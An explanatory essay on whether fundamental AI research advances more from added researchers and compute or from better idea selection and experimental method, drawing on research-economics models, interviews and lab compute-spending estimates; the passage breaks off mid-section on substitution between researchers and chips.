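# Whether AI research advances by adding researchers and computing power or by better selection and method

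## What does it mean to say that more people and more compute are not enough?

Fundamental AI research is the search for new methods or principles of machine learning, in which programs acquire their abilities by training on data. It does not include tuning a known method, running it at a larger scale or putting it into a product. The work requires researchers' time and computing power ("compute"), and a company can buy more of both. Some researchers argue that buying more will not speed up fundamental research by much, because progress depends on choosing the right ideas, testing them well and finding the few people who can do both. Others answer that most of the field's recent advances came from larger computers.

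Economists who model AI research usually measure its output as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training time needed to match it at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700. This measure is a rough gauge of fundamental research because it combines new principles with many small adjustments.

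### From an idea to a decision

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model could learn the same material with less compute if she changed the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training. She writes the code and trains two very small models, one with the change and one without, which might take an afternoon on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. If the change seems to help, she repeats the comparison on larger models, where one run can occupy hundreds of chips. Then someone has to decide whether to adopt the change, drop it, or look for a bug and try again.

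Experimental compute is the computing power used in these trials. It is separate from training compute, which is used for the run that produces a released model, and from the compute used to serve users. Research selection means deciding, at the start and after every test, which problems, ideas and experiments to pursue and which to drop. Research methodology covers how researchers design, compare, measure and interpret experiments. In the optimizer project, this includes tuning both small models equally carefully and checking whether the gap between them exceeds the chance variation between two runs. The small test also needs predictive validity, which is how closely a small test, or a judgment made in advance, agrees with how the idea finally performs. Talent selection means deciding who does this work and who directs it.

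"More people" can mean more capacity for implementation or more research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI systems' research judgment, divides AI research into these two parts. Implementation is writing code, debugging and running experiments, and research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Adding people for implementation lets a group run more experiments, while adding people with taste changes which experiments it runs and what it believes afterwards.

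Jaffe and Sherburn also propose a unit for measuring taste. If an expert needs 20 GPU hours to reach a certain score on a research task and someone else needs 10, the second person has a compute multiplier of two. This unit has two limits that matter for fundamental research. It does not measure how well someone chooses problems, because the problem is given. It also applies to experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of two means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. A laboratory cannot buy the equivalent by doubling its hardware, because extra chips let a researcher run more experiments side by side but do not give her the time to use the outcome of one to plan the next.

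The decision at the end of a project is hard because a correct idea can fail its test due to a bug the researcher does not know about. Ilya Sutskever described this difficulty in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, and was later chief scientist of OpenAI. He relies on what he calls a "top-down belief" about how things have to be when deciding to keep debugging. The same belief would also keep a researcher working on an idea that is wrong.

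### An accounting of experiments

A simple product puts these pieces together:

useful results = number of experiments × share that test a worthwhile idea × share read correctly

If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments in a year, 2% of them (20) test a worthwhile idea, and the researchers interpret half of those correctly, they end the year with 10 useful results. People and compute mostly determine how many experiments the laboratory runs, selection determines what share test a worthwhile idea, and methodology determines what share of those the researchers interpret correctly.

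Doubling any one of the three gives 20 results. Economists express this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Each factor in the product has an elasticity of exactly one, so the same percentage increase in any of them has the same effect. People can disagree about which factor a laboratory can raise, what that costs, and whether raising one lowers another.

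The rate of correct reading can at most double, from 50% to 100%. The share of worthwhile ideas could in principle rise fiftyfold, from 2% to 100%, if anyone could recognize them beforehand. Only the budget limits the number of experiments, and the compute needed to run more is predictable, since twice as many experiments take roughly twice the compute. Nobody knows what it would take to raise the share of worthwhile ideas from 2% to 4%.

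The factors also affect one another. If the laboratory already tests its most promising ideas first, and only 1% of the next 1,000 experiments would test a worthwhile one, doubling the number of experiments yields 15 results instead of 20, an elasticity of about 0.6. Halving the size of each experiment would let the laboratory run 2,000 on the same compute, but if small tests are so noisy that the share read correctly drops from 50% to 20%, output falls from 10 results to 8. The laboratory gains only if that share stays above 25%. If it instead spends half its compute on pilot tests to select ideas, it can run only 500 full experiments, and it produces more results only if the pilots raise the share of worthwhile ideas above 4%.

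The product counts a minor saving and a new architecture as one result each, and it leaves out the 980 experiments on worthless ideas. If 5% of those look like successes by chance, the laboratory has 49 false leads mixed in with its 10 real results, and it will use part of next year's compute to find out which are which. Bad method therefore does more harm than the third factor suggests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which estimates when AI systems could automate AI research, uses a similar formula. It treats research effort as the product of research taste and the rate at which a company can run experiments. Taste in this model covers both the second and third factors of the earlier formula.

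### Three versions of the claim

People who say that more researchers and more compute are "not enough" may mean one of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that returns diminish, with each added researcher or chip yielding less than the one before. Added compute would yield less as researchers work through a queue of ever weaker ideas. Added researchers yield less partly because of the parallelization penalty, the loss that occurs when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. Sutskever, asked by Patel about a server full of copies of himself, expected diminishing returns for a related reason, since a laboratory wants people who think differently. But progress can still be fast when returns diminish. At an elasticity of one half, four times the input still doubles the output,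 and a company whose budget quadruples every couple of years might be satisfied with that.

A stronger version is the bottleneck claim, that adding people and compute yields little unless selection and method improve too. The simple product does not support this claim, because in it doubling the experiments doubles the results whether the share of worthwhile ideas is 2% or 20%. A bottleneck requires inputs that are poor replacements for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input, such as researchers' work, can replace another, such as compute. In the product it equals one. When it is well below one, the scarce input limits the output. If the laboratory's staff can come up with only 20 worthwhile ideas, and 1,000 experiments have covered them all, another 1,000 can at best correct the results for the 10 that the staff misread the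 first time. After that, further compute adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues describe bottlenecks of this sort, and mention a lack of taste in AI agents as one possible reason why human labour could remain the scarce input.

The priority claim is that selection and method matter more than either people or compute. The three factors enter the product on equal terms, so "matter more" has to refer to something outside it. It could mean that doubling the worthwhile share costs less than doubling compute. It could also mean that laboratories differ in output mainly because they choose differently, and only a little because some are bigger. Testing either reading requires figures that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues count the division of research spending between people, data and compute among the biggest unknowns in the subject. The priority claim also does not entail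 the bottleneck claim, because better selection could be the most cost-effective improvement while adding compute alone still gives good returns.

### Who holds what

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known statement on the side of compute in a remark that the programmer Willison (2024) preserved on his blog. Karpathy recalled that around 2011 the field lacked better ideas, and he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. He thought the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, reversed this, because simply training a bigger model improved results on a wide range of practical tasks. Better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". His remark is close to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds that general methods that exploit growing compute outperform human ingenuity in the long run. Karpathy was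 more guarded, however, limiting his point to the present and adding "Possibly not forever".

In the terms above, Karpathy thought the bottleneck claim was true in 2011 but false in the years after GPT-3. But he was talking about progress in what AI systems can do. A company can improve its systems for years by applying training compute to a known method, and that doesn't show how fast anyone will find the next one. He and the sceptics appear to disagree partly because they count different things as progress.

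Sutskever gives much the same history but adds a third period. In the interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he said the dates were approximate. He said scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because putting more data and compute into a known recipe improves the results, whereas companies that fund research can only hope that somebody thinks of something. But he said the data will run out, and he did not believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore sees the field going "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He also said that scaling had drawn everyone into the same work, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

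That last phrase states the bottleneck claim. If ten companies test the same idea, they run ten experiments but explore only one possibility. Sutskever did not count the ideas, and it is hard to see how anyone could, but companies are easier to count. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 research-first start-ups founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Investors evidently think unexplored ideas are worth funding, which gives some support to Sutskever's outlook, though this funding also buys a great deal of compute.

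His own evidence is that famous ideas needed little hardware. AlexNet used two GPUs. No experiment in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 of the GPUs available in 2017. These figures give the size of single experiments in projects that worked. They leave out the number that matters in the accounting above, which is how many other experiments, across all laboratories, went into ideas that failed.

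Patel also pointed out that the Transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would then tell which of 50 ideas is the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that its research compute compares better with its rivals' than it appears from the headlines, because the rivals spend so much on serving users and on products. Patel countered with public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that it depends on how the money is used, and that large companies scatter theirs over many lines of work. This is the priority claim, and he gave no figures to support it.

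Sutskever still concedes that compute matters a good deal. He said that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but lacked the machines to convince anyone. Research today still needs some compute, he said, and much more of it helps anyone trying to build the very best system, especially when all competitors use the same approach. Three days after the interview appeared, he went a little further, saying that scaling will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

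In July 2026 Sutskever acted on this concession. NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker, announced that it would invest in Safe Superintelligence and supply hardware to increase the company's compute about tenfold. Sutskever explained that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits his account, in which a small laboratory first finds the idea and then needs a lot of compute, but does not confirm it. NVIDIA looked at the research before investing, but it also sells the hardware. Outsiders have little evidence for judging the research themselves, since the company had by then raised more than $7 billion and released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

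Some forecasters assume the opposite in their equations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend only on experimental compute and how far algorithms have already come. The simplest model in Cunningham and colleagues has the same form, but with researchers' labour in place of compute. Neither equation has a separate term for selection or method. The first paper presents its compute-only equation as an assumption, chosen because it is plausible and keeps the algebra simple, so the equation is not evidence that ideas are plentiful.

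Forethought, a research organization, interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* and asked them to imagine that AI systems supplied almost unlimited intellectual labour. The researchers thought that the time experiments take to run would still hold progress back, but that such labour could get significantly more out of the same compute through better experimental design, better research directions, stricter priorities and smaller tests. Their guesses at the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed how unsure they were.

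## What happens when more researchers are added?

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. The economist Charles I. Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and Cunningham and colleagues begin their model of AI research from it:

rate of improvement = c × A^φ × R^λ

A is the technology's current level. For AI, this is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. R is research effort, which for now can mean the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The rate of improvement is how much A rises in a year.

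The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity that measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by only about 1.41 (the square root of two), so doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, and multiplying it by ten takes a hundred times as many. The parallelization penalty is one reason λ may be below 1.

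The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the next step. When φ is zero, earlier discoveries neither help nor hinder later ones, and a staff of constant size adds the same amount to A every year. If A starts at 100 and rises by 10 a year, it grows by 10% in the first year, 9.1% in the second and 8.3% in the third. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, but the percentage growth still falls unless φ reaches 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that in models of this kind, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth when φ is below 1.

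People often complain that research has run out of easy ideas, which is a claim about φ, or that researchers get in each other's way, which is a claim about λ. Only λ determines how much a new researcher adds this year, but most of the evidence people cite on the subject does not separate the two effects.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. The paper takes technologies whose progress is easy to measure and divides the rate of progress by the number of researchers. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping up that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s.

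Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing annual research spending by researchers' wages, as the economist Matt Clancy explains in his evidence review for What's New Under the Sun, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. The figures are therefore the number of people a company could hire if it spent its whole research budget on salaries, rather than actual head counts. On this measure, the chip industry's research effort rose almost twentyfold from 1971 while chip density kept growing at a steady 35% a year.

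Farm crops are a useful check because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Research on corn and soybeans rose about sixfold, or more than twentyfold counting only breeding and genetic engineering, but yields did not grow any faster. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved from particular diseases, per clinical trial or publication on them, also declined over the long run. Most American companies got less sales growth per researcher in one decade than in the decade before. Other economists found similar results for companies in Germany and China.

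There are exceptions. For long periods, the amount of research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant while yields kept growing at the same rate. Some measures of health research improved before 1990. Some Japanese manufacturing industries got more productivity growth per researcher between 1996 and 2015, while others got less.

Clancy also describes a master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu (2020) that applies the method to machine learning. Besiroglu compared the number of authors publishing in each area with progress on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. The number of people working on computer vision had risen about tenfold, but progress on the tests had not sped up. Besiroglu found the same for language processing. The number of authors is a crude measure of effort in a field that also spends money on computing power, and the thesis predates most of the investment in language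 models.

Research may look less productive than it is because some researchers are pursuing goals that the usual measures miss. Chip companies also try to make chips cheaper and less power-hungry, and crop scientists breed for drought resistance, which does not show in a good year's yield. Clancy accepts this objection but doubts that it explains the whole decline. Chip research would be as productive as ever only if the share of it aimed at density had fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

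### What falling output per head leaves open

The 18-fold figure is an average, so it doesn't show that the added researchers contributed almost nothing. A company considering hiring needs to know how much one more researcher would add.

Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,000 researchers kept chip density growing at 35% a year in 1971 and that 18,000 do so now. If the industry went back to 1,000 tomorrow, growth would fall to about 2% a year if λ is 1, and to about 8% if λ is 0.5. In either case, the other 17,000 account for most of today's growth, even though the average researcher contributes an eighteenth of what one did in 1971. If λ is zero, growth would stay at 35% because the other 17,000 add nothing to it. The chip record is consistent with all three cases, because nobody has run today's industry with as few researchers as it had in 1971.

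François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests of machine reasoning, took the pessimistic view in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), before these data existed. He argued that science advances linearly, by about the same amount each decade, although the number of scientists and the power of their computers grow exponentially. His evidence was mostly his impression as a working scientist. He wrote that nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that many of the best algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s. To explain the linear progress, he supposed that the first people in a field make the highest-impact discoveries, so each further step takes more effort.

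Chollet backed the explanation with a small simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline.

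The running totals for one, two and three researchers are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, close to 801 multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers (801, 1,133 and 1,387). The individual contributions don't look like an exponential decline, in which each researcher would add the same fraction of what the previous one added. The second adds 39% as much as the first, and the third adds 79% as much as the second. Under a square-root rule, if the number of researchers grows exponentially, results also grow exponentially, at half the rate, until the pool of discoveries runs low. Returns still diminish, but much less than if exponential growth in researchers produced only linear progress.

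The researchers in the simulation also know in advance the impact of every discovery and the resources it requires. The early ones do so well because they choose perfectly. If they had to pick at random, the tenth researcher would do about as well on average as the first, and the field would advance slowly and steadily. So a steep fall in output per researcher can be a sign that the early researchers chose well.

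In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a Slate Star Codex post responding to Bloom and colleagues, Scott Alexander argues that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs isn't a problem and is what anyone should have expected. The American economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and the country now has some 25 times as much research effort as it did then. Before seeing the data, nobody expected growth to keep pace with research. If it had, it would be around 50% a year, and somebody who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018.

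Alexander considers three explanations that he heard at a conference on the paper. The first is that only the best researchers make progress and they would have joined the field anyway, so growth adds only "competent careerists", which would put λ near zero. The second is that grant-writing and badly paid doctorates hold research back, which would lower the constant c. The third, which he favours, is that earlier researchers took the easy discoveries, so φ is below 1. For example, one man discovered phosphorus, the first element of the modern era, by examining his own urine in the 1670s, whereas discovering element 117 took a particle accelerator in Tennessee, a reactor and another accelerator in Russia, and theorists around the world.

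Alexander rejects the first explanation because a larger population should also contain more geniuses. The modern West has perhaps a thousand times as many scientists as ancient Greece had, but not a thousand times as many great discoveries. His argument is more convincing over two thousand years than for the chip industry, whose research effort grew eighteenfold while the population it recruits from at most doubled. An industry growing that fast could easily have hired mostly careerists. Alexander makes a good case that the slowdown in progress per researcher is unsurprising, but that doesn't settle whether a laboratory should hire more researchers.

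Clancy answers a related objection, that progress may be linear. A cook who invents one recipe a year increases a stock of 10 recipes by 10% but a stock of 100 by only 1%, even though inventing recipes has not become harder. Clancy replies that growth models already allow for this. Researchers get better equipment as the economy grows, and under reasonable assumptions this should let the same number of researchers maintain a constant percentage growth rate, but Bloom and colleagues found that it does not.

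### Why a second researcher adds less than the first

Finding λ requires looking at how researchers who work at the same time affect each other's output. The economist Trammell (2026) starts by comparing research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make at least twice as many goods, but doubling its research staff may not double its inventions, because two teams might invent the same algorithm.

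Duplicated work can limit how much a field gains from adding researchers. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and 100 researchers who each pick one at random. On average they cover 63 of the ideas. With 200 researchers they cover 87, so doubling the number of researchers raises the number of ideas tested by 37%, an elasticity of about 0.45. If 100 researchers coordinated and divided up the list, they would cover all of it. Real researchers don't pick at random, but they read the same papers and tend to like the same ideas, which increases the overlap. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some repetition is still useful in machine learning, where a bug can make a good idea fail its first test.

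When researchers divide up work, they have to talk to one another, which takes time. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Ten people who all need to coordinate form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. He drew on experience rather than a controlled comparison, and he had in mind a single product whose parts must fit together. Twenty researchers who each test a different optimizer need much less coordination. Training one very large model, which everyone's code has to work with, is closer to Brooks's case.

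Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying longer or specializing more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teams. Using records of individual inventors, he found that over time they spent longer in education, specialized more and worked in larger teams. Specialization and teamwork were greater in fields with a deeper body of knowledge. These trends fit his explanation, but longer education and larger teams could also have other causes, such as competition for jobs. The burden is probably lighter in a field as young as deep learning than in physics or medicine.

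A field can also produce so many papers that its members miss good ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to become highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans think that researchers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers. If they are right, adding researchers can slow the adoption of ideas that others have already had, an effect the equation does not include.

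Team size may matter as well as the size of the field. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and Evans (2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored a work as disruptive if later works cited it without also citing the earlier works it built on. Small teams scored higher on average, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Alexander Petersen and colleagues later objected that the score depends heavily on how many references authors list, which has grown over the decades. In their own analysis, the relation between team size and disruption was very weak, and it reversed for teams of eight or more.

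Both studies rely on citations, which measure attention directly but progress only indirectly. AI companies also keep many of their best results private, so the studies cover only part of the field. Even if the finding about teams holds, it doesn't count against hiring, because a laboratory with 200 researchers can organize them into forty teams of five.

### Do independent researchers add up?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, made a more radical claim in 2023 about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thought that adding any number of researchers with their own visions would barely shorten the time to a solution, because each would pursue a different approach. Colleagues and support staff could speed up each researcher somewhat, but not enormously. This problem is almost the reverse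 of duplication, since the researchers' work overlaps too little for any of them to save another time.

Adding independent researchers raises the field's chance of success, because only one of them has to succeed. If each direction has a 10% chance of leading to a solution, one researcher gives the field a 10% chance and ten researchers in ten independent directions give it 65%. Soares's claim, however, is about how long the work takes. If every direction requires at least fifteen years of steps that must be done in order, ten researchers still need at least fifteen years.

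How much another researcher adds depends on how crowded the field already is. The gain is small if researchers keep finding that somebody has already tried their ideas. If that seldom happens, the field is probably leaving a lot unexplored, as was arguably true of alignment research in 2023. Soares offered an impression of a few dozen people, not a measurement. In fundamental AI research generally, adding people can make it more likely that somebody finds a new principle while doing little to shorten the years of trial and error that follow.

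### A ceiling on useful headcount

The standard equation sets no minimum time for research. As long as λ is above zero, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would work a thousand times faster and finish a year's progress in under nine hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar criticism about the other exponent. In the standard models, diminishing returns alone never stop progress, but only because the equation has a simple power-law form.

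In Trammell's model, there is a largest useful number of researchers at any given moment, and adding more beyond it has no effect. His example is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to cut production costs. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. The engineers could do more of this at once with tools such as a simulator of the production line accurate enough to test many changes side by side. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for dividing up, coordinating and recombining their work.

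He sees two sources of the limit in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips a laboratory has. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, and only so many can do this at once. Better tools raise the limit, but inventing them is also research and takes time.

Trammell's main concern is what happens once AI systems do the research and their number can grow very quickly. He works through three cases:

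- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters, and the standard models give the right answer.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology as a whole, progress can still accelerate without limit, though it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

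Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, for a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the limits on working in parallel from the growing difficulty of research as a field advances, two effects that are mixed together in the historical data.

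The model only modestly supports doubts about the value of hiring today. Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough in the past, and a shortage of researchers and equipment was the more important limit. But past industries grew slowly. An 18-fold rise over about 45 years is roughly 7% a year, whereas leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. If any human organization is going to hit such a ceiling, a company growing that fast seems a likely candidate.

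### What the figures for AI companies show

There are now enough figures to attempt for AI companies what Bloom and colleagues did for chips. Suppose a technology improves at a steady percentage rate. In the equation, the growing research effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty, which requires

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. A return of 1 means that permanently increasing research effort by 1% eventually makes the technology 1% better than it would otherwise have been.

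For the growth of A, they take a published estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, triples every year. For the growth of R, they combine researchers and computing power. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They round both to threefold. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return of about 1.

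The same method gives a return of around 5 for computer chips, because density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. The comparison with AI is loose, since the figure depends on the unit chosen. Measuring the width of a transistor instead of the number per chip would halve it. But chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, confirm that the return can be high even while output per researcher falls.

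A return of 1 means only that λ equals 1 − φ, so λ could be 1 and φ 0, or both could be 0.5. Doubling the whole research effort would immediately double the pace of progress in the first case and raise it by 41% in the second. In both cases the extra speed fades over the following years, because the field reaches harder problems sooner. The technology ends up twice as advanced as it would have been, which is a lead of about seven and a half months if it triples every year.

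This result, a return of 1, is for doubling all inputs, including computing power. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. Because they put staff and computing power at the same growth rate, the return is 1 whether people account for 90% of research effort or 10%. For the same reason, the figures can't be used to tell which input produced the progress, since the historical record would look the same if all of it had come from the added chips and none from the added researchers.

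If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of adding people alone. A 2024 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model. Doubling the staff with the same computers would then raise research effort by about 26%, and the eventual lead would be two and a half months instead of seven and a half. This assumes that people and computing power can replace each other fairly easily. If they can't, the gain would be smaller.

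The return is uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all stages of training combined. With the same threefold growth in inputs, the return would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The staff figures include people who do no research, and Cunningham and colleagues leave out the computing power that laboratories spend on running AI systems as research assistants, on which they had almost no data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold now, and if progress has not sped up to match, the current return would be lower.

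The constant c includes the effects of selection and method, so the calculation is valid only if c stayed the same. If laboratories became better at choosing and testing ideas over these years, some of the threefold progress came from that improvement, and the return to people and computing power is lower than 1. The return is higher than 1 if laboratories became worse at it, perhaps because they grew so fast.

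Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing the results. They admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with only the number of researchers doubled, with only the computing power doubled, and with both doubled.

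## What does more computing power buy?

Richard Sutton made the strongest case for computing power in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, and the program improves for a while. Then it stops improving, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton named two general methods that keep improving as computers get faster: search, which means trying many possibilities, and learning from data.

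His examples come from four fields. The machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on very deep search, while many researchers had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

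Sutton explained the pattern by the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project around the computer they have, and on a fixed computer, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But soon after a typical project ends, much bigger computers are available, and methods that can use them have the advantage.

Sutton's lesson can be read as advice about selection, since somebody has to find the methods that make good use of a bigger computer. The kind of search that won at chess failed at Go for years while computers kept getting faster, because Go offers far more moves at each turn and nobody could write a good rule for judging a position. Go programs reached the top level only after researchers found a way for them to learn to judge positions. Sutton also chose his examples knowing how they turned out. A researcher in 1990 would have had to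 tell these methods apart from other general methods that used a lot of computation and led nowhere.

So the essay is a good argument against preferring whichever method works best on today's hardware. It doesn't cover how much compute a field needs to discover a method worth scaling up.

### What laboratories use their compute for

In Sutton's examples, the compute goes into training or running a finished system. Training compute is the low-risk investment that Sutskever described. Compute used for experiments produces knowledge, and the results are much less predictable. Many experiments produce no findings. A company can use a good finding in every later model, but its competitors can use it too once they hear of it.

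In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute. According to press reports, the company's 2024 costs included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total.

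Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the released models. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thought had used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. The middle of its ranges puts the cost of that run at around $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of the total.

The other 90% is an upper limit on experimental compute, because it also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures came from documents for investors that partly relied on projections.

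Two later studies found similar proportions elsewhere. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they sold shares in Hong Kong. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, where Morrison and Smith work.

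| Developer or model | Compute for research and development | Share used for final runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without that model, its share is about 12%. The first three rows also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle while researchers debug or wait, which happens more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

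The other runs in the Olmo 3 records included searches for good settings, trials of different mixtures of training data, tests that removed one component at a time, and runs that failed. They took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining and more than 91% at every stage of post-training, which refines the model afterwards. In an earlier project, Morrison and colleagues found that development took only about 50% of the compute. They attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since each has its own settings and data to choose. Much of this work is tuning rather than fundamental research, so a laboratory can use most of its compute on experiments but little of it on finding new principles.

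Less familiar components seem to need more trial runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs for Moshi, a speech model, took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and training stage. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the others.

These proportions count against a simple reading of the bitter lesson. If a company could get everything it wanted by scaling up a known method, it would have no reason to spend most of its research budget on other things. But the proportions are also hard to reconcile with the view that ideas can be tested with little compute. Epoch AI later noted that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion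 in 2025.

### Can researchers stand in for chips?

How much extra compute achieves without extra staff depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, written σ (sigma). Economists often assume that σ is the same whatever amounts a laboratory has, which gives the constant-elasticity-of-substitution model, or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

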